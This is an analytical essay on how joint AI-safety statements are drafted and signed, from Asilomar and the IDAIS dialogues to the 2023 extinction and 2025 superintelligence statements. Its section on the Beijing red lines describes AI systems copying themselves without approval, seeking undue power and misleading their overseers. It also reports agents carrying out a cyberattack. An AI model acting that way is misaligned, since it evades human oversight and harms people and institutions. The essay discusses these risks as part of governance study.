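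Blue and Hogan call many of the principles vague and inconsistent, but their examples show vagueness more than inconsistency. One principle calls for a "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers, and they ask what that means when open conflict is also a normal part of making policy. Another contrasts "beneficial" with "undirected" intelligence, and they object that an undirected system might do good and a controlled one might do harm. Both examples show faults of drafting, but neither shows two principles contradicting each other. This is unsurprising, because a 90 per cent approval threshold offers some protection against contradictions but does not prevent vague wording.

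Some of Blue and Hogan's other complaints are only partly fair. They note that the privacy principle covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them. The next principle does cover "personal data" in general, though it forbids only uses of AI that "unreasonably" restrict liberty. They also think the list assumes that AI will become superintelligent. No principle asserts this, but Weld had formed a similar impression from a single sentence.

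Whittlestone and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that each principle on a list may be acceptable by itself while the values behind them conflict in practice, and that general wording hides these conflicts. They wanted people to identify the conflicts and debate how to resolve them. Their criticism applies even to well-drafted principles.

Some of the Asilomar principles can conflict. Suppose a hospital could make a cancer-detection system more accurate by training it on every patient's records, but a third of the patients refuse. One principle is that people should have the right to control the data they generate, and another is that AI should benefit as many people as possible. Two attendees could sincerely approve both principles and still disagree about what the hospital should do. The list doesn't rank the principles, and the organisers asked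 about each one separately, so attendees never had to choose between them.

### The closed process

Blue and Hogan's other main objection is that invited experts wrote principles on behalf of humanity. The Institute published the principles and most of the talks, but the wider public had no say in the agenda or the draft. Blue and Hogan add that many of the people and organisations behind the process had financial interests in AI, and they quote a warning from Paul Berg, the chief organiser of the 1975 meeting, that it is too late for this kind of self-regulation once corporate scientists dominate a field.

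Blue and Hogan are less reliable about who attended. They put the number of participants at over 1,000, but the organisers' lists, which Conn published, name about 157 people. The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, gives the number as 150. Blue and Hogan also include Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were absent, but Conn's caption to the group photograph names her. Kate Crawford, whom the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) describes as an expert on the social implications of data and AI, spoke on the law panel. Staff from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke about governance.

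The objection still has merit despite these errors. A meeting of about 157 people is more exclusive than one of 1,000, and a few critics in the room couldn't represent everyone outside it. Exclusion meant that Hibbard, who had a specific amendment to propose, saw the text only when he could either sign it or refuse.

### Were the principles a start?

Defenders can reply that general principles are a first step, with details to follow. Patrick Lin told Gizmodo that it made sense to "establish some norms early on" to steer research, instead of leaving its direction to the market. The Institute presented the signatories' comments as a way to start the discussion. This is a fair defence of the vague wording in 2017 only if somebody later made it more specific.

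Within about a year of the 1975 Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, had turned the scientists' recommendations on containing new organisms into guidelines for its grants. The 1975 statement set out specific laboratory precautions, and a funder could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. The 2017 principles included no comparable precautions, and no single funder had similar power over the AI companies.

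California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles in August 2018, which spread their wording but added no detail. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a proposed resolution, would have supported them again as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. According to Blue and Hogan, the list also helped set the agenda for later sets of AI principles. Its influence was mostly on other general texts.

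The clear next step for the principle on autonomous weapons is a treaty, but governments have been slow to pursue one. In September 2026, more than nine years after the vote, ministers and United Nations officials at a forum the Institute cosponsored were still urging states to begin negotiations.

The Institute itself has written more specific texts. Its pause letter turned "commensurate care" into a request to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the Asilomar principle on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people should serve widely shared ideals and benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation. The Institute's 2025 statement goes well beyond this, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

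A company that sincerely believes its superintelligence would benefit everyone can start building it while accepting the 2017 principle, but doing so would contradict the 2025 statement. The newer text is therefore much more informative about what its supporters want. It has more than 106,000 signatures, compared with 5,720 for the Asilomar list, but those totals don't show how many of the people who voted in 2017 would support the ban.

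## Joint statements in which every participant has a veto

A unanimity rule lets one person keep a principle off the list, which required eleven voters in a hundred under the 90 per cent threshold at Asilomar.

A unanimous text offers two guarantees that a list of statements with 90 per cent approval each can't. Everyone has let every line through, so readers don't have to guess how many people accept the whole text. If the participants' own views are consistent, the text is too, and the group can't accept two premises while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. Both guarantees assume that people object to lines they disbelieve, and they often have reasons not to.

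### Bargaining over one text

A participant with a veto compares the draft with what she expects to happen if the group issues no statement. She may accept a sentence she dislikes because she thinks having no statement would be worse. Every participant has to accept the final wording, so adding a participant can narrow the range of possible texts but not widen it.

Suppose three governments are discussing the sentence "Governments should block the release of any AI model that fails a test for helping with cyberattacks." One of them hosts a large AI company and doesn't want to block anything. The three could delete the part about release and agree only that governments should test models. They could add "where appropriate", which would let the reluctant government decide that blocking is never appropriate. They could change "block" to "manage", which one government could read as including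 a ban and another as publishing guidance. Or the reluctant government could walk out, and the other two could issue the original sentence.

Deletion is the compromise least likely to mislead readers, because they can see that the text has nothing about release. A qualifier or an ambiguous verb leaves a sentence that looks like a decision.

Participants with the same formal veto can have very different bargaining power. If a reluctant government's companies build most of the world's advanced models, a statement without its signature would achieve little, so the others will concede a lot to keep it in the talks. A government with no AI industry gains less by threatening to leave.

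Guest and colleagues advise organizers of unofficial meetings between rival countries to avoid this kind of negotiation where possible. They want participants to work out together what is true, set wider political disputes aside, and split into working groups when the main group is deadlocked, which may make it easier to find a position everyone can share. This is reasonable advice for producing a text, but setting a dispute aside also removes it from the statement before drafting begins.

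### Why a doubter may let a claim pass

A veto can also fail when everyone shares the goal of getting the facts right. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled a jury that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that this rule can make wrongful convictions more likely if jurors think strategically, although people usually defend it as a protection for the innocent because one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction.

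Three jurors, who must all vote guilty to convict, start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely. Each privately sees a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. A juror whose clue points to innocence realises that her vote changes the verdict only if both of the others vote guilty. If they are following their clues, two clues point to guilt and one to innocence, so the probability of guilt is 70 per cent. If that is enough for her to convict, she votes guilty against her own evidence. In a jury of six, the same reasoning puts the probability of guilt at 97 per cent. But when several jurors reason this way, their guilty votes no longer show what they saw, and the jury may convict an innocent person even though most of the clues pointed to innocence. In the model, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and wrongful convictions may become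 more likely as the jury grows.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, with laboratory groups of three and six. As predicted, many people under the unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed the other way. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well, because groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

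Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that real jurors talk to each other and that a jury can fail to reach a verdict. Once he added these features to the model, jurors could have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity did well. Feddersen, however, said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that his later research suggested that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

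A drafting group resembles Coughlan's jury more than the original jury, because its members can explain their doubts and revisit a sentence. But pluralistic ignorance can still keep doubters quiet. Collecting private estimates first, as in a Delphi study, would help with that, but not with a delegate who knows that a sentence is true and objects because it would hurt her country's industry.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

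The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and the West, to write statements about extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first dialogue in 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, dates it to 18–20 October. The numbers of signatories below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

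| Meeting | Dates | Signatories | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | 19 | Registering, auditing and shutting down dangerous systems |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | Five red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | Deception by AI systems and loss of control |
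| London | 17–19 April 2026 | The four conveners and others | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The groups wrote quickly. In Beijing, the group discussed research and regulation on the first day and presented its finished statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second, according to the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Somebody had probably brought a draft, though the announcement doesn't mention one. In London, scientists and governance experts drafted and signed theirs in three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

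Not every signatory negotiated the wording. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that participants in Venice spent the first half of the meeting on the statement and then presented it to policy experts who joined for the rest. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, arrived on the second day and signed, so she may well have endorsed a text that others had largely written. Four of the 31 Venice signatories are staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series.

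The organisers call these texts consensus statements but don't explain what happens when someone objects. A participant can refuse to sign, but it is less clear whether she can stop the others from publishing. That probably depends on who she is, since the series could hardly continue without its four conveners. The lists show who signed, but not whether anyone attended and declined to sign.

### The Beijing red lines

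The Beijing group proposed limits on what AI systems may do or be able to do. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they drew five lines. An AI system should not:

- be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance";
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence";
- "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
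- be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The line on copying passes the exclusion test because it rules out something a serious party might defend. It covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so a company couldn't let its AI develop a successor without asking anyone. The line on power fails the test because nobody defends an undue increase in power. Without a qualifier, it would have banned a trading program from making a profit, but "unduly" leaves readers to decide which increases are acceptable.

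The line on cyberattacks is stricter than it looks because of the words "be able to". A model that could carry out such an attack crosses the line even if filters prevent it from doing so, so someone who thinks good filters are enough should have refused to sign.

In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI software site Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Two signatories could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the agents had crossed the line, because the statement doesn't define "serious" losses. The group recognised that someone still had to turn the lines into tests.

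The Beijing signatories asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories included Zhang Peng, who ran the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The statement did not oblige either company to change its budget.

Later meetings built on the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting, says developers must show their national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. Futurism complained that the Venice text was clear about remedies but "relatively vague" about the risks. Consensus texts are more often vague about remedies than about risks.

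### One statement in two languages

IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, and the two versions sometimes make different claims. In the English text of the 2023 statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the group believes AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text uses *jiang* ("will") instead of "may". In English, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system won't cross red lines, but in Chinese they must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

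The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ more. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, prints the English text beside the official Chinese translation. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English version defines "non-state actors" to include any non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while a footnote in the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm that works for an intelligence agency therefore seems to be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

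These look like translation mistakes rather than negotiated compromises. They have the same effect on readers, however, and a participant who checked only one version hasn't agreed to the other. The organisers could ask someone who hasn't seen the English text to translate the Chinese back into English before anyone signs.

### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Less than two weeks after the Ditchley meeting, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This clause passes the exclusion test because it rules out the view, held by some prominent researchers, that such a catastrophe is a fantasy, but it doesn't rule out any policy. The governments mentioned safety testing, evaluations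 and "other appropriate measures" for developers, but left open who decides what is appropriate.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, around 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement that included the aim of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". This clause rules out no one's position, since nobody advocates untrustworthy AI. The list also hides a conflict between openness and safety, because publishing a model's weights makes it more open and, many people think, less safe.

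The United States and the United Kingdom nevertheless refused to sign. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address harder questions about national security. The United States gave its position mainly through Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It apparently objected to where the text might lead. Even a sentence that rules nothing out can lose signatures if governments expect others to cite it later in support of rules they oppose.

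Neither refusal stopped the others from issuing the statement. A government at a summit can usually keep its own name off a text, which is a weaker power than a veto. The remaining signatories still lose that government's support, and in Paris they lost the support of the country with most of the leading AI companies.

The United States returned in New Delhi in February 2026, joining China and more than 80 other countries and organisations in endorsing a declaration that presented "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as a foundation for public trust and economic benefits. Probably no serious party would disagree with that, and the declaration's initiatives were voluntary.

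Governments also have different priorities from the scientists at these meetings. The organisers of the UN's 2026 Global Dialogue on AI governance received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A host who needs dozens of governments to sign therefore can't write only about safety.

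A smaller group of willing governments went somewhat further that September. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes a declaration by the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries, initiated by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain capability levels. Neither the United States nor China joined. A government that thinks national regulation is enough could still sign, because it could explore an institution and then decide against it.

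### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, the United States and China dealt with a disputed word in another way, by each using its own. On 20 September, after talks with China's He Lifeng, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. He said the United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security but, according to The Straits Times, didn't explain how it would work.

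Presidents Trump and Xi met a few days later. As Axios and Reuters reported, the American government then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government said it valued the American use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The choice of name could affect what the two sides discuss. "AI" covers chip export limits and American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models, while "super intelligence" suggests a narrower conversation about systems far more capable than people. The difference does little harm for now, because both governments did agree to meet again. The next exchange is due by November 2026, and its agenda will show whether they had the same dialogue in mind.

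### Approving climate science line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much stronger veto than the AI summits do. Scientists write a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the panel's 195 member governments then meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary sentence by sentence. Any delegation may object. The chair looks for wording that everyone can accept, often by sending the objectors and some of the scientists to a smaller group. The scientists can reject a change that the full assessment doesn't support. Governments accept the full assessment as a whole, without editing it line by line.

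Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) presents the IPCC as a strong example of how exchanges led by scientists can take politics out of global problems. That description fits the IPCC's full assessments better than its summaries.

Delegates have removed some of the most politically useful material. After a 2014 session in Berlin on reducing emissions, the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that governments had cut almost three quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation. He wrote that they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014) discussed the removal of data from the same summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. Climate negotiators could have used those figures to demand more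 from fast-growing middle-income countries. The figures stayed in the full assessment, which far fewer people read.

Approval can also make a summary clearer. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*, compared successive drafts and found that the text tended to grow, partly because delegates asked for explanations. This is only mild evidence that approval improves clarity, because length is a poor measure of clarity and some of the researchers had helped run the process.

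The summaries are stronger evidence that unanimous texts needn't be vague. In 2018 governments approved the finding that, in scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Major oil exporters did not block it. A delegate who wanted a smaller number would have needed support for it in the assessment, and approving the finding didn't oblige any country to make the cut. The International AI Safety Report has no such approval stage. Governments nominate advisers, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content.

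### Why was the Beijing text so specific?

Group size explains very little of the difference between Beijing and Bletchley. If each participant independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that nobody objects is 29 per cent with 24 people and 23 per cent with Bletchley's 29 parties. By the same arithmetic, the IPCC's 195 governments would all accept only about one sentence in 22,000, yet they approve whole summaries because delegates bargain and scientists answer their objections. A national delegation, unlike a single scientist, has ministries at home to satisfy, so Bletchley may have had many more vetoes than signatures.

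Who takes part probably matters more than how many do. Guest and two colleagues, including Fynn Heide, who also organises IDAIS, advise organisers to choose people keen to work with others on AI safety. People who already fear losing control of AI can agree on red lines more easily than governments that came to Bletchley or New Delhi for different reasons.

Officials can still agree on specific statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That is as specific as anything from Beijing, even though the two men led rival states. Officials also sign unofficial texts. For example, Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed the Venice statement, presumably in a personal capacity.

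An explanation based on the burden of compliance fits these cases best. Neither president is likely to have wanted to give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, so the promise required little of them. Zhang Peng could sign the Beijing statement without spending a third of Zhipu's research budget on safety, whereas a government that endorsed the same target at a summit would have faced questions about its own spending and its companies'. At the IPCC, delegates approved a demanding number that bound nobody and cut data that rivals could have used against particular countries. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration fits less well. Most of its supporters have no leading AI company to protect, yet they promised only to "explore", perhaps to leave room for the United States and China to join.

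The unanimity rule seems to matter less than its reputation suggests, although a group that drops it can publish bolder proposals. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists red lines and recommendations from a workshop, on subjects from manipulation to autonomous weapons. The organisers warn that these "do not represent full consensus" but had "notable support" in group discussions. Nobody had to weaken the proposals to win over every participant, but readers can't tell whether "notable support" means most participants or only a few.

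These comparisons all involve different people discussing different subjects, so they can't show whether agreement depended on the consequences of signing or on who was invited. A summit host could test this by asking delegates to vote on the five Beijing lines twice by secret ballot, once as individuals and once as they would on behalf of their governments. If most voted yes as individuals and no for their governments, something other than their private opinions would be preventing agreement.

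## One-sentence statements offered for signature

A government with a veto can keep a sentence out of a joint text, but someone asked to sign a finished sentence can only refuse, and the organisers will then publish it without her. They don't need everyone they approach to sign, but a statement without well-known signatories attracts little attention, so they have good reason to write one that well-known people will sign.

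### How the 2023 extinction statement came about

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian parliamentarians that he initiated the *Statement on AI Risk*. He said that for most of his time in the field, the risk of human extinction from AI had been taboo, and researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. The Center for AI Safety, which hosts the statement, credits him with the idea of using one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus.

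The signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first shared the statement with a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The statement then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. The Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) says that the Center verified signatories by email or personal contact, and that leaders from Meta had not signed.

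It is less clear who settled the wording. One online commenter recalled, without being certain, that the Center spent a long time workshopping the sentence. That is plausible for a text aimed at busy and opinionated scientists, but neither Krueger's testimony nor Roose's article mentions it. Roose also doesn't say whether Hinton and the other early readers could suggest changes.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He avoided promoting a long list of possible policies because that "dilutes the message". The pause letter, released two months earlier, had asked for a specific policy, and few people at the leading companies signed it. Hendrycks also wanted to correct the belief that only "a handful of doomers" worried about such risks. Many people had privately told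 him their concerns, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

### What the sentence leaves open and what it excludes

Signers didn't have to agree on the probability of extinction. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, signed and had put it at about 2 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make an enormous effort to prevent it, also signed. He told Fast Company, for *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who thinks as he does.

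The sentence gives no date, so a signer could expect the danger in five years or in a hundred. It also gives no cause, so one signer may fear a system that escapes human control while another fears terrorists who use AI to design a virus.

The statement's largest omission is a remedy, on which its initiator and its best-known corporate signer clearly disagree. In the week before publication, the signer, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and two colleagues had proposed cooperation between the leading companies, more technical research and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. Krueger, who initiated the statement, has since called for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development. He told the Canadian parliamentarians that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

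The sentence does pass the exclusion test, because some serious people think the risk is imaginary or too small to deserve attention and could not sign without changing their minds. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), for example, quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the extinction claim "BS" and said the real existing risks were global warming and nuclear weapons.

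The word "priority" also implies a rough minimum for the probability of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance means 8 million deaths on average, so a signer can think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it. At one in a billion, the average is eight deaths, and "global priority" becomes hard to defend unless the signer gives great weight to future generations. Signers may well disagree about where the minimum lies between those two probabilities.

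### A signer who did not believe in the extinction risk

On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement was published, Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison. He put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He conceded that he should have focused on that word, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

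Schneier is a well-known security expert who is used to reading texts closely. If he could overlook the most alarming word in a 22-word sentence, others may have done so too, although one case can't show how many. The Center could have found out by asking each signer, in confidence, for a rough probability of extinction this century and publishing the spread of answers. Signers could have answered in a few seconds, and readers would have learned whether 2 per cent was typical or unusually low.

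The Center's press release made the problem worse with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signed sentence is about which risks deserve priority and doesn't say they are equally large. Schneier accepted the comparison with nuclear war but not the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky presumably thinks AI is much more dangerous than nuclear war. Neither had signed the claim in the headline, though readers would naturally have attributed it to both.

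### Is the sentence too unspecific?

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement didn't specify the potential risks or how severe the signers thought they were. A critic in Undark asked what action to mitigate the risk of extinction would look like, and predicted vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. One policymaker later complained in private that they couldn't tell from the sentence whether experts wanted international cooperation to stop people from building dangerous systems. Researchers who only wanted more funding for their own work could also have signed it.

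These critics are right that the sentence gives a government no guidance. A minister could cite it to support either licensing AI developers or funding a few professors. But Hendrycks left policies out deliberately, and the statement was still informative. Before it appeared, someone could reasonably have believed that hardly any leading AI scientists took the risk of extinction seriously. That belief was much harder to defend afterwards, even allowing for signers like Schneier.

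The omission does more harm when people cite the sentence as evidence for something it doesn't address. An official can accurately say that hundreds of experts consider preventing extinction a priority, but she is guessing if she says that they therefore support her bill.

### Did the signers have something to gain?

Other critics thought the companies were advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center's funding opaque and speculated about a link to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say when legislators wrote the laws. The newspaper also quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI served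 Altman's marketing strategy.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan objected that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed regulations that would further entrench their own power. They warned against people who want to profit from creating a danger and also be trusted to control it. The journalist Natasha Lomas, quoted in Salon, noted that the statement didn't ask for a pause, and that a pause could have hurt OpenAI's lead.

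Altman's behaviour that month gives the charge some support. According to DW, he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the European Union's planned AI rules went too far, and then partly retracted the threat. The sentence doesn't mention any rules, so he could sign it and oppose the EU's without contradicting himself. An executive's signature on it is therefore weak evidence that he would accept limits on his company.

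But marketing doesn't explain the whole list. Hinton had left his job at Google before he signed, and the signers included more than 100 professors of AI. Undark's critic suggests that academics also benefit, because a technology that could end humanity makes their research look important. If that were their main motive, they would probably have spoken up much earlier, but Krueger remembers colleagues who feared that doing so would damage their careers. Krueger has a stake in that account, though Hendrycks's remark about private concerns fits it. Meta's leaders did not sign, although they also had a commercial interest in making AI seem powerful.

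A signer's motive does not affect whether the risk is real, but it does affect how much a reader can infer from the signature. A public list of names has an advantage over an anonymous vote because a sceptical reader can exclude everyone who works for an AI company and see who remains.

Lazar and his co-authors also asked why the signers had chosen extinction over more urgent problems. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, and that the statement didn't mention climate change, which had very likely already begun to do catastrophic damage. Hendrycks replied to such criticism that societies can manage several risks at once. That is harder when the risks compete for the same budget. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction *a* priority without saying what anyone should give up for it, so people who agree with all of it can still disagree about funding.

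### The 2025 sentence on superintelligence

Unlike the 2023 sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a specific policy, a ban on superintelligence. The ban could be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. A short introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

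A company racing to build superintelligence could sign the 2023 sentence but not this one. The newer sentence still leaves unclear when the prohibition would affect anyone. The blogger TheZvi signed it, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he interprets it as asking for no pause now and stopping only work with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

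The two conditions for lifting the ban, broad scientific consensus and strong public support, are both hard to define. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, how many of them make a broad consensus, and whether they must agree that a system is safe or only that it is probably safe. The Institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo, but a government would still have to decide how much support is enough. One of TheZvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

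The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the statement because of these conditions. He thought any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", since enforcing it would take a global body with almost unchecked power. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue if nobody was allowed to build a system until it was proven safe. He added that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

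To Ball, "not until" sounded like a rule that somebody would have to administer, while "never" sounded like an expression of values. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed and had assumed that the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. TheZvi suspects that Ball is wrong about himself and would have objected to an outright ban as well. Either way, a drafter who adds a qualification to win over moderate readers can't be sure they will see it as a concession.

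Supporters replied that a statement can express an aim before anyone has worked out the details. Scott Alexander, the blogger who attended the 2017 Asilomar conference, defended vague statements of values as a way for people to find out that others care and then develop plans. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that people demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, whereas experts disagree about how close any particular AI system is to superintelligence. The analogy shows that it can make sense to support a prohibition before settling its definitions, but not that a prohibition on superintelligence would work.

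### Who signed each statement, and how many

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both statements, but most of the other famous names differ.

| | 2023 statement on extinction | 2025 statement on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What signers ask for | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Other prominent signers | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates | Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
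| Signatures on the day of launch | More than 350 | More than 15,000 |
| Latest published total | More than 700 | 71,390 or 134,015 |

The prominent signatories announced in 2025 include no head of a leading AI company, as might be expected when several of these companies say they intend to build what the statement would prohibit. They do include politicians, former military leaders and celebrities. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* counted more than 800 public figures at launch, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named both Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

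The Center for AI Safety now reports over 700 signatures on the 2023 statement, up from the 600 it reported in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's pages give different totals for the superintelligence statement. The statement's website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, but a list of the Institute's open letters had shown 134,015 in June. A third count is just over 106,000. The Institute may be counting different things, such as all submissions and only those it has checked, but it doesn't explain the difference.

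The Center lists AI scientists and "other notable figures", while the Institute invites anyone to sign, so none of these totals shows that experts prefer the 2025 sentence. The Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the signer directly or the signer has announced it publicly. These checks make fake names less likely, but the signatures still aren't a survey of people who know about AI.

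The number of signatures can also rise even as some earlier signers have second thoughts. TheZvi, who signed both statements, thinks that many people's positions on AI risk have become much worse since 2023 and suggests asking the original signers to reaffirm that sentence. The number who did so would be more informative than the hundreds of names added since.

### People who agreed with a ban but would not sign

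About two years after the 2023 statement, another group privately circulated a short text in favour of banning superintelligence. The organisers aimed it at people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies. Some said they agreed with it but declined to sign. The organisers collected their reasons and replied to each one.

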